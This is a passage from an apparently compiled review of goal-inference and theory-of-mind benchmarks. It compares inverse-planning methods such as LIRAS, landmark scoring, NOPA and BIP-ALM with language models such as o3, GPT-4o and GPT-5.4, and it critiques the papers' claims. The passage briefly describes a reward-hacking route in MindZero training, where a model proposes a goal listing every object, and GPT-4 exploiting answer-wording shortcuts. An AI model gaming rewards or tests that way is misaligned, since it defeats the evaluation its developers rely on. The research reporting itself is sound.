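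OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, is the strongest competitor to LIRAS. It had higher correlations than LIRAS when the key colours were inverted (0.79 against 0.74), with two players (0.81 against 0.78), and in judging the cost of the astronaut's terrain (0.80 against 0.75). With two keys per door, they scored almost the same. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the correlations, so these measures don't show that either is better.

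LIRAS was ahead on the other measures, three of them by a wide margin. Its lead was largest on the astronaut's rewards, at 0.87 against 0.33. The paper gives o3 an average of 0.63 on "classical" social reasoning tasks, but that figure matches the average over all nine rows of the table. o3 averaged about 0.53 on the four classic measures, which cover the food-truck and astronaut tasks, so the paper's figure understates how far it trailed there. On the five gem puzzles, o3 averaged 0.72, close to LIRAS at 0.76.

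### The same walk under a different rule

o3 did clearly worse on only one gem puzzle, the one with reusable keys, where it scored 0.52 against 0.75 for LIRAS. With only 16 animations, the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but Ying and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong.

There are four gems, A to D. The player walks a few steps up and turns right. Under the basic rules, people and LIRAS both rated gem B the most likely goal. It is on the right and needs no key, and a player after any other gem would have gone to the closer blue keys on the left. When keys are reusable, the single blue key at the top right can open both of the blue doors between the player and gem A. The player could then be turning right to fetch that key for A, so people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely.

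The animation is identical in both cases, so an observer that relies on direction or distance will give the same answer twice. The change of rule did affect o3's answer, but in the wrong direction. It rated A and B about the same under the basic rules, where B was the better answer, and favoured B when keys were reusable.

Ying and colleagues print one justification, apparently from o3, that rates B at 60 and A at 10. It correctly describes the plan for A, including the trip to the key and the two blue doors, but gives A a low rating because the plan is long. That rating reflects how easy A would be to reach from here. If all the gems are equally likely at the start, it should depend on whether a player who wanted A would have made these first few moves, and with a reusable key they would. The length of the remaining route would be relevant if players prefer nearby gems, which an observer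 might reasonably assume.

LIRAS's task is easier than this comparison suggests. The instructions specify the available actions and the size of the grid. Every model received this information, but LIRAS depends on it, whereas people can usually guess, for example, that a student won't walk through a building. LIRAS also reads the scene cell by cell, which wouldn't work on an ordinary photograph or in a world without a grid. Its advantage is that once the rules are written down, the answer automatically reflects any change to them.

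These results cover models from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so its scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

### When the player also speaks

People often ask for help without fully explaining what they need. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) adds instructions to the gem puzzle. A simulated player, the principal, moves a few squares and gives an instruction. A helper, either a language model or a person, has to work out which gem the principal wants and fetch the right keys or open the right doors.

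In one scenario, the principal walks left, stops next to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" The principal's position suggests that the goal is the gem on the far side. That gem is also behind a yellow door, so a good helper brings both keys, although the principal asked for only one.

There are 20 scenarios: eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete instructions and six with ambiguous instructions. The researchers scored whether the helper identified the intention, chose the best actions and planned them efficiently. They built a language-model helper called Tomcat, ran it on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B, and compared it with 52 people doing the same task.

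One version of Tomcat received general information about the task and two worked problems. The other received seven examples with the reasoning written out. With those examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as people. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the human participants had the same information as the first version and didn't see the seven examples. It shows that these models could match people when given more guidance than people had.

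GPT-4o did much worse in the study by Ying and colleagues, where its correlation with people's judgments on the basic gem puzzle was 0.40. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Tomcat had worked examples and the principal's words as well as the movements, and a request for a red key rules out many possible goals before any inverse planning begins. Tomcat was also scored on finding a good answer, while the gem puzzle measured how closely GPT-4o matched the way people divide their confidence among four gems.

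### Few of these agents really fail

These varied suites contain very little failure. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark includes needless detours, but they end at the object. In AGENT, some agents stop short of an object because they don't want it enough. A student looking for a food truck may set off in the wrong direction, but reasonably, because part of the campus is out of sight. The astronaut chooses routes that suit the ground and the packages. Ying and colleagues describe no gem puzzle in which the player plans badly or gets stuck, and their animations are hard because a sensible path fits more than one gem. In the instruction task, the request is flawed, but the principal's walk is sensible.

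Observers can do well on all of these tests while assuming that agents plan correctly. LIRAS makes that assumption by modelling the agent as Boltzmann-rational, so it should have the same trouble with a wasted key as the Boltzmann observers in the earlier experiments. Its correlation of 0.79 on the basic gem puzzle doesn't show how it would respond to an agent's blunder.

The reusable-key design could be adapted to test whether an observer allows for bad planning. In the earlier example, the player uses the only key on the first of two doors in front of gem A, while gem B lies in the open. This is a good plan for reaching A if the key also opens the second door, but a blunder if the key works only once. The player's moves are the same and A is the natural answer in both cases, so an observer that switches to B when the key works only once has not allowed for bad planning. The test would also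 need some trials in which B is the goal, since an observer could otherwise do well by answering A whenever the player touches a door.

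## Planning-problem suites and how models score on them

The largest collection of goal-inference problems comes from automated planning. In almost all of these problems, the agent reaches its goal and the tester hides some of its actions, so they test how well an observer can infer the goal from an incomplete record.

In a goal recognition problem, the observer receives a domain (the rules, in PDDL), a start state, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order. It returns the goal or goals it finds most likely. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines the task so that the observed actions always belong to a plan that reaches the true goal, which excludes failed demonstrations.

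In one example, block D starts on B, block E starts on A, and the candidate goals are towers spelling RED, BED or SAD. The agent puts D on the table, E on D, and R on E. An observer who sees every action can read RED off the finished tower. If the tester deletes the two actions that involve R, the remaining actions fit BED as well as they fit RED.

### Comparing costs

Ramírez and Geffner judge each goal by how much the observed actions would cost an agent that wanted it. For every candidate, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between the two costs, Δ, gives the likelihood:

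P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

A larger β means the observer expects the agent to stick more closely to cheap plans.

Suppose someone leaves their office and steps left. The library is four steps away if they start left and six if they start right. The café is seven steps away if they start left and five if they start right. Δ is therefore 4 − 6 = −2 for the library and 7 − 5 = 2 for the café. With β set to 1, the likelihood of stepping left is 0.88 if the goal is the library and 0.12 if it is the café. If both goals were equally plausible beforehand, the observer is now 88% confident that the person is going to the library.

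An earlier version of the method, from 2009, kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so a single wasted step could rule out the true goal. In the cost-difference version, a wasted step only lowers the true goal's probability. Neither version can identify a goal that the agent has made impossible to reach.

When the agent is only walking around a map, its starting point and current position are enough to rank the goals in the same order as its full path would, as Masters and Sardiña (2018) showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*. The steps taken so far add the same amount whichever goal the agent has, so they cancel out. This leaves each goal's distance from the current position minus its distance from the start.

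This makes the ranking robust to detours, but it can also discard the evidence from a failed attempt. If someone walks to a door, finds it locked and returns to where they started, the two distances are equal for every goal and the ranking returns to its initial state, even though a person watching would have learned a lot about where the walker wanted to go. Puzzles with keys are different because picking up or using a key changes what the agent still has to do.

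Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, score a goal by dividing the cost of its best plan by the cost of its best plan that includes the observed actions, instead of subtracting one from the other. They aim to help robots choose plans whose goals are easy to recognise. Stepping left on the way to the café adds two steps and scores 5/7, or 0.71, while the same detour on a 50-step walk scores 0.96. Subtracting the costs would score both detours the same. The ratio seems more sensible for people, who probably care less about two extra steps on a long walk.

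### Counting necessary steps

Planning twice for every candidate goal is slow. Pereira and colleagues avoid it by using landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. To build RED, for example, the agent has to hold E at some point. The basic score is

score(goal) = landmarks of the goal reached so far / all landmarks of the goal

The method fills in some of what is missing from an incomplete record. If an agent can only reach C by way of A and B, the method counts all three once the record shows the agent at C.

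Suppose an observer watching the agent build the RED tower sees only two actions, the agent lifting E off A and placing it on D. Together with the start state, these actions establish six of RED's ten landmarks, five of BED's ten and five of SAD's eleven. RED scores highest at 60%, followed by BED at 50% and SAD at 45%.

RED is the correct answer, but the agent's actions are weaker evidence for it than its high score implies. The two actions establish three of RED's landmarks, and BED shares all three because it also needs E on top of D. RED ranks first only because the R block was free from the start. A landmark score measures how close a goal is to completion, whereas a posterior also depends on how well the goal explains the actions. Pereira and colleagues also tried giving less weight to landmarks that several goals share. RED still ranked first with 58%, followed by SAD with 44% and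 BED with 42%.

A plain landmark count might still do well on some real failures. The earlier agent, for example, used its only key on the first of gem A's two doors, while gem B was in the open. It has reached one of at least three landmarks for gem A (the first door open, the second door open and the gem in hand) and none for gem B. The count therefore favours A, because it doesn't depend on whether A is still reachable.

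Pereira and colleagues' filter discards candidate goals that the agent can no longer reach, for instance because it has used up something it cannot replace. This saves time when every agent succeeds, but if an agent wastes a key it needs, the filter could discard the goal it was actually pursuing.

### The Pereira and Meneguzzi collection

The standard set of problems is the *Goal and Plan Recognition Dataset*, which Pereira and Meneguzzi released in 2017. It covers 15 domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages, pushing boxes around a maze and attacking computer servers. Each problem is a bundle of files containing the rules, the start state, the candidate goals and the correct answer.

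Pereira and colleagues tested their methods on 6,313 of these problems. They built on six domains from Ramírez and Geffner and used planning programs to generate plans for the other nine. They hid part of each plan by keeping each action with a probability of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. They created up to three such versions of each plan and also kept the complete one. In Blocks World, the stacking domain, the 10% setting leaves an average of 1.8 actions from a plan of about 14, and the observer must choose among 20 goals.

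The gaps can fall anywhere, so an observer may see only the last action of a plan, unlike in a demonstration that stops halfway.

The landmark score ranked the true goal first every time when given the complete plan. Pereira and colleagues proved that it must, although other goals can tie with it. The proof assumes that the record is complete and accurate, that the agent succeeds, and that no candidate goal contains another. A perfect score on complete records therefore results from the method and doesn't measure how hard the problems are.

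The cost-difference method was sometimes less accurate when given more of the plan. In Ferry, where a boat carries cars one at a time, its accuracy fell from 89% with a tenth of the plan to 50% with all of it. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it fell from 71% to 29%. The likely cause is the 20-minute limit on each problem. More observed actions make the planning harder, and the average time in Ferry rose from about 4 minutes to 17. The landmark methods took less than a second. So an observer, including a language model, may be using the evidence even if its accuracy doesn't rise when it gets more.

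The collection includes suboptimal plans, but Pereira and colleagues report them together with the optimal ones, so the results don't show how much detours hurt goal recognition. The detours also come from planning programs that stop at a workable plan, and they may not resemble human mistakes. Even among good plans, a program may tend to produce one kind. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this bias by including multiple plans.

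### Adding actions that never happened

Four of the domains also have a noisy version, in which the tester adds two random actions to each record. The table shows how often three methods included the true goal in their answer when the record contained half the plan plus the two random actions.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Landmark score, averaged over the parts of each goal | Landmark score, weighted by rarity | Cost difference |
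|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus (a student's activities) | 2 | 75.9% | 78.2% | 94.5% |
| Intrusion Detection | 16.6 on average | 83.3% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| Grid with keys and locks | 8.3 on average | 85.5% | 83.3% | 3.3% |
| Kitchen | 3 | 28.8% | 64.4% | 48.8% |

No method is best in every case. The cost-difference method scored 3.3% on the grid, well below the 12% expected from blind guessing, which suggests that it failed outright rather than just made poor inferences. This is possibly because a random extra action can leave no sensible plan that contains everything in the record.

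The published grid figures for the 2009 version look wrong. It returned about eight of the 8.3 candidate goals on average, so it should almost always have included the true goal, but the reported rate is only 4.4%.

Sohrabi and colleagues designed a method for unreliable records in 2016. It generates many good plans for each goal (1,000 in these tests) and uses them to allow for missing or spurious actions. Pereira and colleagues could not get the original code, so they wrote their own version, which ran out of time on every noisy problem. Their comparison therefore shows that the method is slow, but not how accurate it would be with more time.

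This kind of noise differs from real failure. A spurious action exists only in the record, as when a faulty sensor reports something the agent never did, so it doesn't affect the rest of the plan. A real mistake changes the world, and therefore what the agent has to do next. Ignoring odd actions is a good strategy for noise, but it can discard the most informative part of a failed attempt.

### Language models on four of the domains

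In 2026, Gusmão and colleagues gave four language models 1,879 problems from the collection. Besides Blocks World and Campus, they used Driverlog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots, in which cranes and robots move containers. The Dock-Worker Robots plans are by far the longest, averaging 52 actions.

The prompt described the model as an expert in goal recognition and explained the file format. It then gave the PDDL rules, the objects and start state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give every candidate a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for first place, and only then explain its reasoning. The prompt included no worked examples, and each model attempted each problem once.

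The first five numeric columns show how often the answer included the true goal, and the last two show the average number of goals per answer.

| Observer | 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Goals returned at 10% | Goals returned at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark score | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
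| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When GPT-OSS-20B is shown little of the plan, it scores well above the landmark method, probably because it returns nearly four times as many goals. Its precision, which corrects for this, was 27.6% at the lowest setting, against 39.4% for landmarks. On the same Blocks World problems, Pereira and colleagues let a landmark method return every goal within 10 percentage points of the best, and it was right 59% of the time with 4.6 goals. Within 20 points, it was right 86% of the time with 8.9 goals. GPT-OSS-20B fell between these, at 63% with 6.6 goals.

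With complete plans, GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as the landmark score, with slightly higher precision (94.2% against 89.1%). In Dock-Worker Robots, both missed two of the 28 complete plans. The landmark score's misses are unexpected because the proof implies that it should reach 100% on complete plans, as it did on the dock plans in Pereira and colleagues' tests. The new version of the score may work differently, or the two problems may be faulty.

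It is also odd that GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model. Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how well each integrates new evidence. A simpler explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B probably reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.4 had almost no room to do so. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, including a line for every candidate and the final explanation. Its score of 78.5% is therefore a poor measure of its ability.

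As the share of the plan shown to GPT-5.4 rose from 10% to 30%, its accuracy fell by ten points. But the average number of goals it returned fell from 4.6 to 2.0, and its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%.

### Does GPT-4o ignore the evidence?

GPT-4o inferred the correct goal 44.3% of the time when shown a tenth of the plan and 44.8% when shown all of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on prior knowledge of such problems and fails to use the observed actions.

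However, the number of goals GPT-4o returned suggests that it did use the observed actions. As it saw more of the plan, the average fell from 4.1 goals to 1.8, and its precision rose from 16.4% to 32.1%. It kept the same accuracy with less than half as many guesses, which required information that most likely came from those actions.

The next table compares GPT-4o with an observer that returns the same number of goals at random. The chance figure is the average number of goals returned divided by the number of candidates.

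| Domain | Right with 10% seen | By chance | Right with 100% seen | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 100% | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| Blocks World | 43.5% | 26% | 41.3% | 10% |
| Driverlog | 45.2% | 38% | 46.4% | 18% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 35.7% | 32% | 25.0% | 26% |

Averaged over all the problems, GPT-4o's margin over chance grows from about 12 percentage points to about 27. It clearly uses the evidence in three of the domains. In Dock-Worker Robots, it does no better than chance even when given the whole plan. That result fits the claim that it ignores evidence, but it may instead be losing track of 52 actions.

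Gusmão and colleagues take GPT-4o's perfect score in Campus as a sign that general knowledge is enough when there are only two goals. But at the lowest setting, GPT-4o nearly always returned both goals.

The mix of problems also differs between complete and incomplete plans, which affects the averages. Each complete plan gives one problem, while most plans give two or three incomplete versions, so Campus, where GPT-4o always scores 100%, makes up 9% of the complete problems but only 3% of the others. With the same mix throughout, GPT-4o's accuracy on complete plans would be about 41% and its precision about 28%. Its accuracy would fall slightly as it saw more of each plan, but its precision would still rise well above 16.4%.

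GPT-4o still picked the wrong goal most of the time when it was shown every action, while GPT-OSS-20B almost never did. Gusmão and colleagues also write that none of the models reliably improves as evidence accumulates, but this contradicts their own results, in which GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose at every step, from 67.3% to 96.9%.

### Empty answers and wrong answers

Qwen 3.5's scores are very weak evidence about whether it can infer goals. In Campus, it was right 80% of the time when given 10% of the plan, 0% when given 30%, 100% when given 70%, and 0% when given the whole plan. Guessing at random would be right half the time, and an ordinary weakness in reasoning would not produce such jumps.

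Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing usable. After about 12,000 tokens of output, one answer was only "You put x on table". Qwen 3.5 wrote more than any other model, so it may sometimes have run out of tokens before reaching its answer, but Gusmão and colleagues don't establish the cause.

Qwen 3.5 could do well when it answered. Given 70% of the plan in Driverlog, it returned one goal on average and was right 81% of the time, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 74% and GPT-4o at 48%. Given the complete plan, it returned almost nothing and scored zero. A tester should report the share of unusable answers separately and then score the rest, remembering that a model may fail to answer harder problems more often.

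GPT-4o makes different mistakes. Its answers are readable but often don't match the facts. In one Blocks World problem, the agent put down block D, and GPT-4o wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned D, when several did. In another, the agent moved blocks T, H, A, W and R, but GPT-4o chose a goal that depended on M and O. GPT-4o gave these explanations after its scores, so they may not show how it produced the scores, but a model that gets the candidate goals wrong is unlikely to compare them well.

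GPT-5.4 handled missing steps better. In one record, the agent lifts block A, picks up P, and puts P on A. The robot hand can hold only one block, so at least one step is missing between lifting A and picking up P. GPT-5.4 identified this gap and still found the only candidate goal with P on top of A. Given a complete plan for a ten-block tower, however, it misplaced one block and chose the wrong goal.

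Another of GPT-5.4's mistakes is more relevant to flawed behaviour. The agent put U on T and then C on U, which spelled CUT, one of the candidate goals. GPT-5.4 noted that CUT was complete but chose CURT because the agent seemed to be partway through a larger tower. The prompt didn't say whether the record was complete, so the agent might not have finished. But CURT needs R between U and T, and an agent building it would normally have put R on T before adding U. CUT explains the actions without assuming a mistake, though an observer could still give CURT some probability in case the agent had planned badly.

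### What a complete plan gives away

In the explanations that Gusmão and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-20B usually worked out the state of the blocks after the observed actions and counted how many facts in each candidate goal were already true. This is almost bound to work with a complete plan, because every fact in the true goal holds at the end. The model needs to follow the actions accurately, which is hard over a long plan, but it doesn't need to consider why the agent took them.

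The same strategy can fail when part of the plan is missing. In one problem with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B chose a goal whose four facts all seemed to hold, but the agent was only passing through that state on the way to a different goal. An agent that gets stuck creates the same difficulty, but it never reaches its goal, and no later action can correct the observer's guess.

The results with half the plan visible are therefore more informative about goal inference than those with the whole plan visible. With half visible, the landmark score, which simply counts necessary steps, had a precision of 63.7%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, 32.1% for GPT-5.4 and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

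Familiar names may help the models too. Gusmão and colleagues describe earlier research in which language models nearly matched classical planning programs on standard problems, then did much worse when researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. They cite *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), among other works, for the near-equal performance. That research concerns making plans, and recognising goals may depend more or less heavily on names. They left tests with renamed objects for future work.

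They also excluded noisy records, and a model could get every problem right while assuming that nobody ever fails. A tester could check for that assumption with the same prompt and scoring by replacing the plans with ones from a short-sighted planner and keeping only those that reach a dead end. A model could then no longer find the goal just by counting the facts that hold at the end.

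## Household-task suites and how models score on them

In a simulated home, a tester can measure goal inference by whether it is useful. The observer watches someone set a table or look for a remote control, then either helps or answers questions about what the person wants. These goals are closer to everyday life than collecting gems or building towers of letters. But the people are mostly programs that plan sensibly, so the difficulty usually comes from missing information and rarely from their mistakes.

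### Watching and helping

Watch-And-Help, a 2021 challenge, has two phases, which *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes as observation and collaboration. In the first, a helper watches a recording of an agent called Alice doing a household task and infers her goal. In the second, it joins her in a different home and helps her reach the same goal. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that a person can also take control of Alice. The most successful helper in the original challenge guessed the most likely goal and planned for it. Helpers that guessed wrong could do harm, for instance by undoing work Alice had finished.

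The recording makes the inference fairly easy, because the helper sees a complete and successful performance before it has to act. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the recording in its Online Watch-And-Help task, so the helper has to infer the goal while the task is under way. There are 661 possible goals of five types: setting a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal and getting snacks. The helper isn't given the list of types, so it may be uncertain which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go.

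The measure is speedup:

speedup = (steps the person needs alone) / (steps needed with the helper) − 1

If a task takes 100 steps without help and 80 with it, the speedup is 0.25, or 25%. A negative speedup means the helper made the task take more steps.

Puig and colleagues' method, NOPA, combines a neural network with inverse planning. The network proposes 20 goals the person might have, based on how the home has changed since the start. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something outside the predicted plan, NOPA discards that goal. When no goals are left or the 15 steps are up, the network proposes 20 new ones. NOPA chooses help that is useful for many of the remaining goals. For example, if it is clear that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, NOPA hands over the plates.

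On 100 test tasks in two unfamiliar apartments, NOPA gave a larger speedup than any other helper that had to infer the goal. A helper that knew the goal from the start reached a speedup of 1.29, which means the person and helper together needed less than half the steps the person needed alone. When ten people controlled the main character in 40 trials, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

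NOPA discards a guess after one unexpected action, so a person's mistake could make it drop the right goal. This could happen if someone who wants three forks absent-mindedly opens the fridge. The network might propose that goal again soon afterwards, because its input is only the state of the home and not the person's route. NOPA can therefore recover from a mistake without learning anything from it.

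More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to propose goals and attach probabilities to them. Training rewarded a model for goals that made the person's actions likely, so nobody had to label the true goals. But a model could earn this reward by proposing a goal that lists every object in the house, because such a goal explains almost any action. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by having a larger language model judge whether each goal was plausible.

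| Source of the goal guesses | Speedup with simulated people | Speedup with 12 real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for the task | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 19.7% |

With real people, the difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the large models without extended reasoning, because a helper has to react quickly, so the table does not show their best performance. The figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 1.29, because participants in this version could not see the whole home.

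Speedup measures inference and helping together. In a gridworld that Zhang and colleagues also used, a simulated person brings two coloured blocks together and makes a random move 15% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup there because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. MindZero reached 23% to 24.5%, but its prompt said that the person always fetches the nearer block first, a hint the other models did not get. Testers interested in inference should report the accuracy of the guesses alongside the speedup, as both papers do.

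CLIPS, an assistant that Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues described in 2024, infers a person's goal from both their actions and their instructions. Suppose someone carries three plates to the table and asks for "some forks". The request doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three. CLIPS considers the joint plans that the person might have in mind for the two of them, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give that instruction under each plan. It then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still plausible. In VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments, and in a two-player gem puzzle, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and helped more than a system that took instructions literally, inverse planning from actions alone, and GPT-4V. Its judgments were also close to those of human raters. CLIPS assumes that the person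 is cooperative and has a sensible plan, and Zhang and colleagues list it among earlier methods that either assume a lot about people or need heavy computation.

### Questions about someone searching a home

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses direct questions about goals and beliefs. Its 134 videos, made in the same family of simulators, show a person looking for an everyday object and contain an average of 36 actions each. Each of the 600 questions comes with a clip, a written description of the apartment and the person's actions, and two possible answers.

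Neither the video nor the text is always enough on its own. In one clip, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up and seems to be heading for either the cabinets or the microwave. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. To decide whether she wants the cupcake or the wine glass, an observer needs the video to rule out the glass and the text to know that the cupcake is in one of the places she may be heading for.

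The test has 300 questions about beliefs (three types of 100 each) and 300 about goals (four types of 75 each). The table shows the percentage of questions observers answered correctly when they had both video and text. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4V was OpenAI's leading model for images and text when Jin and colleagues ran the test. BIP-ALM is Jin and colleagues' own method, used here with the small language model LLaMA 2.

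| What the person does | Right answer | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is about to open a container that holds the object | Thinks it is inside | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Is about to open a container that does not hold the object | Thinks it is inside | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Passed a container earlier and never went back to it | Thinks it is not inside | 100 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
| Ignored one object, and now heads for a container with another | The object in the container | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
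| Heads for a container, but does not think the object in it is there | The other object | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
| Opens a container and closes it without taking anything | An object that was not in it | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Heads for a nearby container, with more places to search beyond it | The object further along the route | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| All questions | | 93.0 | 44.0 | 76.7 |

The second row comes closest to a failed attempt. Jennifer walks up to a cabinet that holds chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine, and the model must say whether she thinks there is a cupcake inside, assuming she has been trying to get one. She probably does, since she would otherwise have no reason to open the cabinet, but she is wrong and her search is about to fail. GPT-4V was right 94% of the time when the object was in the container and 13% of the time when it was not, so it seems to have answered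 according to where the object was, not where the person thought it was.

But the clip stops before Jennifer opens the door, and the question states her goal, so the observer never has to infer it from a failed search. The questions in the sixth row do require this kind of inference. In one example, Karen opens an oven with a cupcake and a plate in it, then closes it again. She would have taken the plate if she had wanted one, so she is more likely to want a salmon. On these questions, GPT-4V almost always chose the object in the container and scored 4%. That is too far below chance to be random guessing, and reversing every answer would have given 96%. Jin and colleagues suspect GPT-4V assumed that the goal had to be something inside the container.

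The written description may cause part of the difficulty. People got 65% of these questions right from the text alone and 83.3% when they also had the video.

### How BIP-ALM chooses an answer

BIP-ALM stands for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. It uses inverse planning, with a language model in place of the planner.

1. **It turns the video and text into symbols.** A vision system records where things are in each frame. GPT-4 turns the text into facts, such as a cupcake being in the microwave, and into a list of actions.
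2. **It merges the two.** The result is one sequence of states and actions. If the video and text conflict, the text wins.
3. **It turns the two answers into hypotheses.** Each contains a goal and a belief about where the goal object is.
4. **It keeps track of what the person could have seen.** At the start the object could be anywhere. Whenever the person looks somewhere and does not find it, BIP-ALM removes that place from the person's list.
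5. **It rates the actions.** A language model reads the state, the goal and the list of places, and BIP-ALM takes the probability that the language model gives to the person's actual next action.
6. **It compares the hypotheses.** Each one gets the score below, and the higher score wins.

score = P(belief | what the person has seen) × Π P(action | goal, belief)

The sign Π means multiplying the probabilities of all the actions together. When Elizabeth is about to open a microwave with no water glass in it, the language model assigns this action a probability 1.82 times as high if she thinks there is a glass inside as if she does not. For Karen and the oven, the evidence favours the salmon over the plate by a factor of 1.32. If both answers in each case were equally plausible beforehand, these factors would give probabilities of about 65% and 57%. BIP-ALM gets the answers right, but it is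 far less sure than most people would be.

BIP-ALM uses language models with only six or seven billion parameters. Without extra training, it still beat GPT-4V, scoring 59.7% with LLaMA 2 and 65.3% with GPT-J. Jin and colleagues then trained both models on 20,000 examples from 1,000 other videos. This raised the score on the open-and-close questions from 29.3% to 72.0% with LLaMA 2, and from 16.0% to 56.0% with GPT-J. Before this training, the models had apparently not learned that someone who finds what they want will take it.

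The training videos came from the same procedure as the test videos, so BIP-ALM was trained on the behaviour of the same simulated people. It also received the correct outlines of objects and people in each frame instead of having to recognise them. Jin and colleagues then had three people control the character in two new apartments and made 120 questions from the results. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0%, about the same as before. The method therefore doesn't depend entirely on the simulated planner, though three players are too few to show much about how people's behaviour varies.

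### What the answer options give away

Given how the question types are defined, a simple rule answers all 300 belief questions. If the person is about to open the container the question asks about, they think the object is inside. Otherwise, they do not. Applying the rule requires only the last action of the search.

The goal questions are harder to answer with a shortcut. An observer that always named the object in the nearest container would get every question in the fourth row of the table right and every question in the fifth and sixth wrong. But the wording of the fifth type reveals the answer, which is always the object not mentioned in the question's opening condition. For example, when the question begins "If Mark doesn't think there is a water glass inside the seventh kitchen cabinet" and the options are a water glass and a cupcake, the right answer is the cupcake.

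GPT-4 seems to have picked up this kind of pattern. Given only text, it answered 42.7% of these questions correctly without examples and 100% with two examples in the prompt. On the open-and-close questions, its score fell from 2.7% to zero when it was given examples. Better reasoning about goals should have raised both scores. Jin and colleagues gave no example questions in their main test, and anyone who uses the suite should do the same.

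A program tracked each search and used what the person had seen and how the simulated planner worked to rule out goals and beliefs that did not fit the person's actions. Each question pairs an option the program had ruled out with one it had not. The second counts as the right answer, even if it isn't what the person was actually looking for.

This makes little difference for a planner that never makes mistakes, but it could matter a good deal with real players. If a player looking for a plate overlooked the one in the oven and closed the door, the program would rule out the plate as the goal, and an observer that allowed for the oversight could be marked wrong. The questions from the three human players used the same procedure. Jin and colleagues tried 120 main-test questions on people, and most participants agreed with the official answer to each one, so the answers are reasonable for sensible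 searchers. To test inference from mistakes, a tester would have to score answers against the goal the player was given.

### Helping, hindering and failing to help

MuMA-ToM (Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite that puts two people in the home. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 900 three-choice questions about 225 episodes. A third of the questions ask what someone believes about an object, a third ask whether one person is helping the other, hindering them or acting independently, and a third ask what one person thinks the other is trying to do.

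An example from Liao and colleagues shows why the second kind matters for failed behaviour. Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, but it isn't there. If Jessica thought it was in the cabinet, she was trying to help and failed, but if she thought it was on the table, she was probably misleading him on purpose. Kevin's search fails either way, so an observer can't judge Jessica's intent from the outcome and has to work out what she believed when she spoke.

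LIMP, the method introduced with the suite, also uses inverse planning, but it represents goals, beliefs and actions in ordinary language instead of the fixed symbols BIP-ALM uses. This makes it easier to include what people say as well as what they do. With GPT-4o, LIMP scored within six percentage points of human participants on questions about beliefs about objects, but 18 to 27 points below them on the other two kinds of question. BIP-ALM, which was built for one person looking for one object, did no better than chance on these three-choice questions.

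### The newest scores

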